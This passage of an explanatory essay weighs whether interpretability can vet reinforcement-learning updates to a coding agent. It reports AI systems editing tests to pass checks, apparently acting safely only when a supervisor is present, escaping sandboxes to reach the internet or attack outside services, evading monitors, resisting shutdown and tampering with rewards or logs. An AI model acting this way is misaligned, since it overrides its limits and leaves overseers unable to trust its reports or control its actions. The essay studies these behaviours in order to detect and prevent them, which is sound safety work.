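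- Did the agent do harm while it gathered the experience behind the update?
- Will the candidate explore more dangerously than the current model?
- Did the agent's choice of what to try steer the update?

Past harm took place outside the neural network, so reviewers should look for it in the machines' logs, including those of failed episodes. To prevent harm, someone has to know before each action what the agent is about to do, what outcome it predicts and how uncertain it is. The action is easy to get from a coding agent, because it writes each command as text and software can hold the command until a check has run. The prediction is harder to get, because the same command can follow from different predictions. An agent might delete a folder because it predicts that the folder holds only temporary files, or delete it while predicting the loss of customer records. Uncertainty matters because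 an agent that predicts no damage may have good grounds, or may have learned nothing about that command.

To judge future exploration, engineers would compare these readings from the current model and the candidate on the same tasks. To find out whether exploration steered the update, they would also need to know which options the agent could have tried but didn't.

### Staying safe while learning

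*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid puzzles, each of which isolates one safety problem. In the puzzle for safe exploration, a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island to a goal. At every step it receives its distance to the nearest water, and the designers want this distance to stay above zero even during learning. A robot that learns a safe route only after falling in a thousand times hasn't explored safely. Standard exploration methods pick some actions at random, so they can't guarantee safety.

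Another puzzle concerns agents that change how they explore. The agent can earn 50 points for reaching some gold, and 5 more for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. The whisky raises its exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 0.9. If random moves are spread evenly over the four directions, an agent with exploration rate ε makes its intended move with probability (1 − ε) + ε/4. One agent in the study had a rate of 0.2 before drinking, so the whisky would cut its chance of making the intended move from 85% to 32.5%.

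Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, handle this badly. Q-learning estimates what the agent would earn if it could follow the best course of action. After the whisky, the best course is still to walk straight to the gold, so Q-learning underrates the drink's harm. Someone could read that plan correctly from the network and still mispredict the agent's behaviour. The exploration rate in these agents is usually a setting in the code around the network, and language models have similar settings for how randomly they choose words. Reviewers should compare these settings as well as the weights.

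### Reading a plan before the agent acts

The best evidence that researchers can read an agent's next moves comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two studies from 2025 examined a network design called DRC, which learns from reward alone and has no built-in model of how the game works. Its activations form a grid that lines up with the board, so each square has its own set of activations.

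Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a trained agent over 3,000 episodes. They labelled every square with what the agent later did there, such as the direction in which it next pushed a box off the square, or "never" if it didn't. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 activations at that square in one layer. On 1,000 new episodes, the probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets several moves before the agent followed them. The decoded routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

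Bush and colleagues also edited the plans to test whether the agent uses this information. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations of each square on the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted to the activations at the start of the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they edited. Edits to the route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random vectors of similar size worked in 4% to 34%.

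Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without probes. They found individual channels, each holding one number per square, that were active wherever a box or the agent would later move in a particular direction. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Editing the channels closest to the output changed the next action as intended in 99.7% of cases, but only 53.2% for channels that represent the agent's own route, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

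The researchers also worked out much of how the plan forms. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another can take its place. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. Screening updates at a gate requires this kind of knowledge. If a proposed update enlarged those weights, then even before running the candidate, engineers would have a reason to expect longer plans.

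Both studies aimed to understand planning, but a monitor could use the same readings to stop the agent from pushing a box into a corner. The monitor would have to wait until the plan settled, because Bush and colleagues saw the agent form an obvious route and then drop it for a better one. It would also miss any push that the agent wrongly predicts to be harmless, because the push would look harmless in the plan. Sokoban is poorly suited to studying uncertainty, because the whole board is visible and each move has only one possible result.

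A coding agent would be much harder to read this way. Bush and colleagues had five possible labels for each square and could check every label at the end of the episode. A coding agent can write any command, its activations don't line up with a map of the company's servers, and some damage takes weeks to appear. Engineers could still train a probe to detect a few familiar dangers, such as deleting data without a backup, if they had enough labelled examples.

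### Routes that a model never tries

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran the gridworlds with language models. The models received each grid as text, with no description of the goal or the rewards. The researchers first tested larger models without further training, then trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles. Their training method samples four attempts at the same task, then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

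On the island, the models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. Each step costs a point. Suppose three attempts wander for 50 steps and score −50 each, while a fourth walks into the water after six steps and scores −6. The average is −39, so the fourth attempt is 33 points above average and training reinforces walking into the water. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45, but none of the four attempts did, so training couldn't reinforce it.

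Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. The models could already parse the grid and head for the nearest apparent reward, so they settled on a strategy before they had come across the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. Giving the models a longer memory of past moves didn't help, nor did giving credit to individual steps instead of whole attempts. A small bonus for varied output changed nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent. Scale didn't reliably help either, as only one of three training runs with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal. The models could learn from reward, since at every size they learned one puzzle, a walk past lava whose position shifts between training and testing.

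This explanation fits the island best because the safe route there also earns the most reward. In two of the other puzzles, the visible reward doesn't favour safe behaviour, so finding the safe strategy might not have been enough. Leike and colleagues' agents, which started with no competence, also did badly on such puzzles.

Scale does seem to have made a difference in one of these puzzles. Crossing a tile on the short route to the goal loses the model 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, which in the original puzzle happens in half of all episodes. A hidden safety score subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. A model that always crossed the tile would lose an average of 15 points per episode on the visible reward, and so couldn't score above 35. The figures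 fit a model that had found the safe route but used it only when the supervisor was present, although Çağatan and Zhao say that it hadn't discovered the safe policy. This reading may be wrong, because the figures are rounded and training stopped before these runs had converged.

Examining a model's internals could help show whether it chooses its path based on the supervisor's presence. A probe that detects the supervisor would prove little, because the information is in the input and the probe could find it even if the model doesn't use it. Researchers could instead edit the model's representation of the supervisor, as Bush and colleagues edited representations of routes, and see whether the model changes its path. They could also check whether a model represents water as a goal before training reinforces that mistake, although Çağatan and Zhao found it just by reading the models' attempts.

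Examining a model's internals cannot reveal a safe route that the model never computed. If an attempt has one chance in 1,000 of taking the safe route, a group of four attempts will include it about 0.4% of the time, and the other groups provide no information about it. Data attribution has the same gap, because it can only score episodes that happened. Engineers can partly fill this gap without looking inside the model by writing a safe solution themselves and calculating the probability that the model assigns to it. If the probability is tiny, more sampling is unlikely to help, and they should add the solution to the training data. For code, this probability will understate the model's chance of producing the repair, because the same repair can be written in many ways, but engineers can still compare it between versions of the model.

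A gap in the data may also be deliberate. Researchers found in 2026 that language models can be made to limit what they explore, and so resist reinforcement learning. A transcript may look the same whether an agent never thought of an option or thought of it and avoided it. In principle, researchers could distinguish the two cases by examining the agent's internals, much as Bush and colleagues used probes to detect routes that the Sokoban agent considered and dropped. But they would have to suspect which option was missing and build a probe for it.

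### Exploration that reaches real systems

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got access to the live internet, which it was not supposed to have, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Its task was to find information about the author of a blog post, and most of the questions contained clues from the task. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools.

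OpenAI said the reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly, so the incident is a clear case of unsafe exploration, separate from any fault in the reward. A penalty makes an action less likely only after the agent has taken it, and by then the agent has contacted the outside system. OpenAI still decided not to resume training that model.

The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued until someone stopped it by hand, about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A probe on the agent's activations might have triggered an alert sooner, but prevention would still have required an automatic block.

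OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Before that, it had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents had not found a route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times describes a pilot review in which two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. Reviewers who rely on logs to find past harm will miss whatever the logs leave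 out.

OpenAI had also paused some training earlier in the year, for two weeks, after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold when it announced this pause in August.

Anthropic also paused some training after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 1 September, but some of the high-risk environments remained paused. The Claude incidents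 and the Hugging Face attack happened in tests, not in training, although Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their training environments as a source of the problem.

Some evidence also suggests that a new version can explore more dangerously than the previous one. OpenAI says that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached a limit of their environment, while a newer model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. The company learned this by observing the model's behavior. A gate would need to detect this tendency before the model had access to anything valuable, which would require either running the candidate in strict isolation or finding an internal signal that reliably comes before such attempts.

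### Keeping exploratory changes separate

Some AI safety researchers have proposed confining the changes that exploration causes to a set of weights that engineers can monitor and remove. They would first use interpretability to find a few directions in the model's activations linked to an unwanted trait, such as a tendency to cheat. During training, they would split every update in two. They would put the part that acts along those directions into an adapter, a separate set of weights whose output is added to that of the main network, and the rest into the main weights.

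For a layer that computes h = Wx from its input x, the gradient with respect to the weights W is δxᵀ, where δ lists how the loss changes with each entry of h. If P is the projection onto the unwanted directions, the main weights receive (I − P)δxᵀ and the adapter receives Pδxᵀ. At that step, the two parts add up to the original gradient.

If this worked for the coding agent, the 50 episodes of test-editing would mostly change the adapter. Engineers could watch it grow, identify the tasks that caused the growth, make the tests in those tasks read-only and restart from an earlier copy. They could also finish training and throw the adapter away. If they penalised the unwanted directions instead, training could reward the model for cheating in ways the probe didn't detect. The adapter creates much less pressure to evade the probe, because it lets the model learn whatever earns reward.

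The agent would still use the adapter during training, so it would still take the harmful actions. The method could make the candidate safer to run, but it would not help the people whose systems the agent had damaged during training. It also depends on finding the right directions. A later layer might rebuild the same behaviour from signals that the projection let through. The main weights might also come to rely on the adapter for honest repairs, so engineers would have to test the model again after removing the adapter. The idea's supporters say these possibilities have yet to be tested.

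### What the reviewers could learn today

Reviewers looking for harm in the coding agent's past exploration should start with the logs. The model's activations could also reveal near misses. A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text, so engineers who saved both can recompute them and look for commands that the agent ran even though a probe indicated that it predicted damage. Those episodes may have ended well by luck, and the reviewers could drop them from the batch.

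Interpretability can help most in judging whether the candidate will explore more dangerously than the current version. Researchers can already read a Sokoban agent's next moves, change them and explain part of the mechanism. For a coding agent, reviewers could use a probe to compare the two versions on already labelled kinds of recklessness, but they would still have to run the candidate in isolation to look for new kinds.

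Inspecting the agent's internals can't yet show whether its choices steered the update. The reviewers would learn more from the failed episodes, from safe solutions written by people for comparison, and from a second training run that includes those solutions.

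## Can interpretability reveal the side effects of an update?

The coding agent may damage the systems around it while it fixes bugs, and training on its 1,000 episodes may change how it behaves on other tasks. Interpretability is more useful for finding changes in behaviour than for finding damage to systems, because the gate can compare the network before and after training.

### Damage to the surroundings

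Some researchers have tried to penalise disruption in general. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one such impact measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. In a simple form, it replaces the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over n auxiliary goals, which need not relate to the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ scales the penalty.

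Suppose one auxiliary goal is to restore yesterday's customer records. The agent has a 95% chance of succeeding if it does nothing now, but only a 5% chance if it deletes a backup folder, so the deletion adds 0.9 to the sum. Taking an administrator's password would also raise the penalty, because the formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Changes by other people affect both Q values, so the agent has little reason to prevent them, unlike a robot that tries to keep the whole room unchanged.

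The penalty depends on the agent's estimates. If those estimates don't reflect that the folder holds backups, both Q values are the same and the deletion incurs no penalty. The penalty also misses any loss that the agent predicts but that doesn't affect an auxiliary goal. Engineers who could read the agent's predictions directly, as Bush and colleagues read a Sokoban agent's routes, could catch these losses, but not those the agent failed to predict.

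### Emergent misalignment

An update's side effects can be much stranger than forgetting. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models then gave malicious advice, deceived users and argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it in a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which gave harmful or toxic answers to about 4.7% of the test prompts.

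Tests on the intended task miss this because they cover nothing else. A company that trains its agent on bug fixes will check bug fixes, where the update may well be an improvement. A tester who also asks general questions could still miss the problem. If 4.7% of answers are bad, 20 independent questions produce no bad answer about 38% of the time. Checking that the model still refuses harmful requests isn't enough either, since a misaligned model can give harmful answers to innocent questions.

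Reading the training data may give no warning of an update's side effects. For example, data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it more dishonest, and Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model (cited in Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*).

One explanation is that a language model can already imitate many personas because it learned from text by many kinds of people. Training on insecure code could teach the model each vulnerability separately, or it could strengthen a persona that doesn't mind harming users. Strengthening the persona lowers the loss on every example but also changes how the model behaves everywhere else. Other researchers think that ordinary learning from data, or the geometry of the model's internals, explains the effect. The coding agent's 50 dishonest episodes are also a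 narrow flaw, and reinforcement learning can produce similar effects.

### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Model diffing might reveal a change like this without anyone guessing which question to ask. The simplest version, the Activation Difference Lens, comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It doesn't require the training data, and it has four steps:

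1. Run the old and new models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, and record the activations of a middle layer at the first five tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Subtract the old model's activations from the new model's and average the result at each of the five positions. This gives five vectors δ.
3. Translate each δ into words. A technique called Patchscope inserts the vector into the model while it processes a short prompt, then records which tokens the model predicts next.
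4. Add a multiple of δ to the new model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates whatever the training changed.

One of their test models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Patchscope decoded its δ into tokens such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about coffee for cat lovers.

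Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models, each narrowly trained to have a known quirk. Twenty treated false claims as true, six gave harmful advice and showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. GPT-5 received the tokens and the exaggerated answers, could send five prompts to both versions of a model, and had to work out what the training was for. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it could only chat with them, even with 50 prompts. It scored at least four out of five on 30% of the models with the activation data and on 1% without it.

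These figures overstate how useful the method would be for deciding whether to approve an update. GPT-5 could pass by recognising that a model had trained on medical topics, but the company's engineers already know that their update trained on bug fixes and need to learn what else changed. When GPT-5 had the activation data but couldn't send prompts, it reliably detected misaligned training data or strange behaviour in only three of the six misaligned models.

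Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss slightly by always leaning towards baking, whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the component of the new model's activations along δ with the old model's. Loss on the training data rose in all three models, so this bias had helped there. Loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them. The third had changed too much overall to give a clear result.

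This explains why narrow training leaves clearer traces than ordinary training. The traces became much weaker when the researchers added web text equal to a tenth of the training data. When they added as much web text as training data, GPT-5's average grade never rose above two. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

The coding agent's update is somewhere in between. All 1,000 episodes involve code, so δ would probably point to code. Only 5% of them involve editing tests, so training would push the model much less towards editing tests everywhere. The trace of coding might also hide other changes. But Minder and colleagues could still read the traces of narrow training when they compared the new model with a version from before its chat training, even though that comparison also included the changes from chat training.

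### Crosscoders

An average difference blends every change into one vector, whereas a crosscoder can separate them. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text, combines them into one short list of active features, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list with a separate dictionary. Each feature i therefore has two vectors, dᵢ(old) and dᵢ(new), whose lengths indicate how much each model uses it. The ratio

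‖dᵢ(old)‖ / (‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖)

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally. It approaches 1 if only the old model uses the feature and 0 if only the new one does.

Standard crosscoders often fail on narrow updates. Training rewards a crosscoder for reconstructing activations with a limited number of features, so it spends them on patterns that occur all the time in both models. A rare change adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, even if it makes the model dangerous. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by adding a term to the loss:

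‖Δ − (W_new − W_old)z‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, z lists the active features and each W is one model's dictionary. The researchers reserved 20% of the features for what the models share and excluded them from this term, so the other features had to account for the difference. They also had each model answer 100,000 prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. The answers differ in ways the update caused, which strengthens the signal.

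They tried this on ten models with the same kinds of quirk that Minder and colleagues had used. They counted a trial as a success if adding or subtracting a feature changed the planted behaviour and the texts that activated the feature made sense. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, compared with six for the best older design and four for another.

The models with emergent misalignment each had two important features. Adding the first to the original, well-behaved model made it misaligned, which suggests that the update had strengthened something already present. Subtracting this feature from the misaligned model reduced the misalignment, but the effect was smaller. The second feature controlled refusals. Adding it made both versions refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Engineers who tested only for malicious advice would have missed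 this change in refusals.

The researchers knew what to look for in all ten models, so the result doesn't show that an engineer could recognise an unfamiliar side effect from a list of features. They also checked for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of a model, and every ratio stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. A gate for approving updates would need a harder check that uses harmless updates, because every real update changes something.

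For the models with false facts or emergent misalignment, the features helped another language model identify the training about as well as the Activation Difference Lens had. They helped less with the cat-loving model.

### Comparing output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared models without examining their activations at all. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. For each token v after a piece of text x, Diff Mining calculates

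Δᵥ(x) = logit of v in the new model − logit of v in the old model

With the recommended settings, it does this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. The update has made the tokens with the highest counts more likely almost everywhere, though they may still be too unlikely to appear in an answer.

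Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on updates diluted with ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every level of dilution, including when there was twice as much ordinary text as training data, and it led to better guesses about the purpose of the training. This matters for the coding company because few real updates use training data as uniform as 40,000 documents about cakes.

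A harder test used a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide those beliefs. One pass of Diff Mining surfaced tokens related to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Some beliefs surfaced only with a particular kind of text, such as one about colour words in Spanish answers, which appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

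The method may have missed about two thirds of the beliefs. Kocher and colleagues also had the full list of 52 when they matched tokens to beliefs. An engineer without the list would see "chocolate", "Perl" and "aluminum" and have to work out what the model believed about each. The method still narrows the search, and it takes little enough compute to run on every candidate. It needs the full set of output scores from both models, which a transcript doesn't contain.

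### Forecasting side effects

All these comparisons require a trained candidate. A forecast based on the data and the current model could help engineers anticipate side effects before training and choose which behaviours to test afterwards.

To test how well people can predict the effects of training from the data alone, Ye and colleagues built datasets with surprising results. Their software searched for sets of about 150 prompts and answers that changed a small model's behaviour but looked like ordinary training data and showed AI auditors no sign of the effect. The search produced 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user, although some were easier to predict than others. One dataset consisted of everyday questions with no sign of distress, yet the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

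Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read datasets from the collection and chose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%. If only the behaviour that the dataset was built to cause counted, the researchers scored 21%, GPT-5.6 scored 57% and guessing would have scored 12.5%.

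The 86% figure is less impressive than it looks. In most of its other correct answers, GPT-5.6 predicted that the model would resist shutdown, an effect that 67% of the datasets caused. Giving that answer every time would have scored higher than the human researchers did. The effects of ordinary data might be easier to predict, since the search favoured datasets that fooled auditors. Some of the effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the training on the same data.

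Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, bring the model's internals into the forecast. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then to avoid it. The difference between its average activations in the two cases is a vector v for that trait. To screen N training examples, they compare the activations aᵢ on each training answer with the activations aᵢ′ on the model's own answer to the same prompt:

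shift = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ′)·v / ‖v‖

A large positive shift suggests that training will strengthen the trait. The coding agent wrote its own training episodes, so both terms come from its own behaviour, and the shift would measure only how its successes differ from its typical attempts. That is the right comparison, because a model that imitates an unfiltered sample of its own attempts learns nothing on average. But an engineer must name the trait in advance, just as someone using per-example attribution must choose a property to measure.

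The formula also omits the training method, which can change the result. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights on insecure code in two ways. Training a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation) activated a misalignment persona, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), but training all the weights on the same data did not. Screening the data would have given both runs the same score. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) proposes that the risk is greatest when the training method has little capacity and the flaw in the data is well hidden or far removed from general misalignment.

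Using a persona vector to prevent the side effect can also make it worse. In another of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, pushing a model away from the persona during training raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while a push of the same size in a random direction lowered it. Removing the persona's direction from the activations reduced misalignment. The increase comes from a smaller model trained on openly bad medical advice, with one run per condition, so the result may not hold for other models or training data.

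Researchers have had some success with a related problem, predicting the side effects of steering a feature. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) used statistics about each feature to predict how cleanly steering it would work. The predictions were useful in three models and weak in a fourth, and the best predictor varied between models. Steering changes activations temporarily, so this doesn't establish that the same approach can predict the effects of training.

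### Forecasts that need the trained model

Kassem, Shi and colleagues say that their method, MNEME, predicts side effects. It compares the original model with an already trained one, so it predicts only the results of later tests. This is still useful for a gate, because a candidate can be trained without being accepted.

MNEME trains a crosscoder on general text and finds features that the update strengthened or weakened. A language model describes these features and sorts them into categories. The researchers then compare the categories with the subjects in which the updated model's test scores fell. After training that removed hazardous knowledge, accuracy was between 92% and 98% in three models, compared with 47% for random guesses. For emergent misalignment, where the researchers looked for features linked to harmful answers, the results table gives an accuracy of 68.2%, but the introduction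 gives 50%.

The results for harmless training are less encouraging. MNEME found features linked to harmful answers with 92.9% accuracy, but GPT-4o reached 94.1% without access to the model's internals, by reasoning about what such training usually does. In the tests for harmful features, MNEME also had perfect precision, and its accuracy equaled its recall where both were reported. This suggests that every case in those tests was a real side effect. If so, the tests couldn't measure how often the method raises false alarms.

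Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, made more precise forecasts from outputs alone. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, then measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as cooking or home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

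where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −0.8 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs about 21% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 38%.

Roughly the same line fit different models and training settings. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Among the exceptions was a model called OLMo, which had a slope of 0.16 for one pair of subjects, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

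Engineers can also use this research to limit how far a flaw spreads. Low-rank training and weight decay barely changed the slope, but unsafe advice spread less from medicine to home repairs when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers (a slope of 0.37) than when they trained only the first three (0.63). For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

To use such a line, the coding company would measure how often the candidate edits tests and use that to estimate how often it would cheat elsewhere, such as in a security review. It would first need to fit the line to earlier updates that had cheated in both settings. The published lines are for written advice, so the company can't use their numbers for an agent that runs commands.

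### An audit that reads only answers

An audit of outputs can also look for side effects that nobody specified in advance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group prompts by subject and have both versions of a model answer them. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how they differ. Another scores how well each of a series of new answers fits the hypothesis's description of one version or the other, without being shown which version wrote it. A statistical test keeps only the hypotheses that distinguish the versions, and limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Each hypothesis costs about nine cents to write and check.

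To test the audit, the researchers told one of two copies of a model to adopt a persona, then asked both about unrelated subjects. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, and the audit identified the persona in all 144 runs. On average, 65% of the unrelated subjects were enough to reveal it. These personas came from instructions rather than training, and probably affected most of the answers. Behaviour that appears in 4.7% of answers would be much harder to find.

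The audit also found unexpected effects of real changes to models. After engineers edited ten facts in a Llama model, its answers drifted to politics in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edited facts concerned Albania's capital. The model also became more likely to justify harm or deception, though a standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses about personality passed the statistical test. On prompts about real people and things, about ten of 50 hypotheses passed, mostly because the model left answers incomplete or got facts wrong.

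The Harry Potter results show how much the audit depends on its prompts. The audit also examines typical answers, so it can miss failures that are rare or need an unusual trigger.

### Safety training that survives an update

Some updates do little damage to safety. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested four open-weight models on 144 simulated tasks with tools, such as freeing disk space without deleting anything important. The models did badly at first, usually because they acted before gathering the information they needed. Plaut trained them to act more safely, then trained them again to be more helpful, and measured

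persistence = (S_both − S_helpful) / (S_safe − S_helpful)

where S_both is the safety score after both rounds, S_helpful the score after helpfulness training alone and S_safe the score after safety training alone. If these were 1.84, 1 and 2, for example, persistence would be 84%, which is the figure Plaut found.

This differs from earlier results on chatbots. Kassem, Shi and colleagues cite research in which ordinary instruction training weakened a Llama model's safety by as much as 25%, and in which just ten specially written examples made it comply with most harmful requests. Those studies measured refusals, while Plaut measured whether agents carried out legitimate tasks carefully. Plaut suggests that a careful agent may already be close to the best available helpful behaviour, so later training would change it little. The training method may also have limited the change, because it penalised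 the model for moving too far from its safety-trained version.

The coding company can't assume that its own safety training would survive as well, particularly over many updates. Across all of Plaut's training runs, the models that gained helpfulness tended to lose safety (R² = 0.77), even though the data included attempts that scored well on both. A large gain on the company's benchmark is therefore a reason to repeat the safety tests, which can be run without looking inside the model.

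### Choosing between internals and outputs

Internal comparisons have the clearest advantage when an update is narrow and nobody knows which questions would expose its effects. For example, nothing in the cat lover's number sequences would lead a tester to ask about pets. Researchers can also show that a change inside the model causes the new behaviour by adding or removing a feature and seeing what happens.

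The advantage of activations over outputs may be smaller than the gap between 91% and 39% suggests. In that comparison, GPT-5 without activation data could send at most 50 prompts of its own, whereas the audit by Pope and colleagues compares many more answers and tests each hypothesis statistically. None of the diffing studies used such an audit as its baseline. Kocher and colleagues also did better with output scores than Minder and colleagues' method did with activations. Engineers need outputs anyway to measure the rate and severity of a known problem, because they can't infer from a feature's strength how often the agent will misbehave. Model diffing also has nothing to compare when an update changes only the code around the network, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

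For the coding agent, the engineers could start with Diff Mining and an audit of ordinary answers, then use a crosscoder to investigate anything suspicious. They would get a clearer comparison by checking 200 episodes by hand, then training one version of the agent on the honest ones and another on 200 unchecked episodes. Both versions would learn to fix bugs, so comparing them would cancel out much of the effect of the coding training. But the unchecked set would contain only about ten dishonest episodes, which might be too few to produce a difference the engineers could interpret.

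## Can interpretability reveal that a reward function has been hacked?

The coding agent's 50 dishonest episodes passed their tests, so a gate that only counts passes will treat them as honest repairs. If the agent edited the tests only in its own temporary copies of the projects, the company's checker, which runs the tests and reports the score, remains intact. Training on those episodes may still teach the agent to cheat, but engineers can use the checker to score the candidate on new tasks. They lose that option if an update rewrites the checker itself, because the altered program will score every later update.

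Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward process with three parts: a reward function, which is usually a program, a mechanism that supplies it with information, and often a way for people to correct it. They count interference with any of these as tampering and call other kinds of reward hacking gaming. The coding agent could do any of these things:

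- It could game the checker by writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers.
- It could tamper with the reward function by editing the tests, or by misleading the people who maintain them.
- It could tamper with the function's input by forging the log that the checker reads.

Tampering can look just like honest work. When a bug report describes a faulty test, for example, editing the test is the repair. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering in terms of conditions that the designers rely on, such as a rule that the agent leaves certain files alone. Nobody can find those conditions in the agent's weights, so the designers have to state them. Comparing files will then reveal most changes to a checker written in code. Zhang and colleagues could see from a few lines of Python that their self-rewriting agent had deleted its logging code. Interpretability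 matters more when the checker is a neural network, or when the model that proposes an update also judges it.

### Present and future reward functions

An update that changes the reward function can be scored by the current function or the new one. Suppose update A makes the coding agent better at finding bugs and doesn't change the checker, so it scores 10 either way. Update B rewrites the checker to give full marks for anything. The agent would then do little useful work, so update B scores 2 by the current function but 100 by the new one. A system would choose A if it judged updates by the current function and B if it judged them by the new one.

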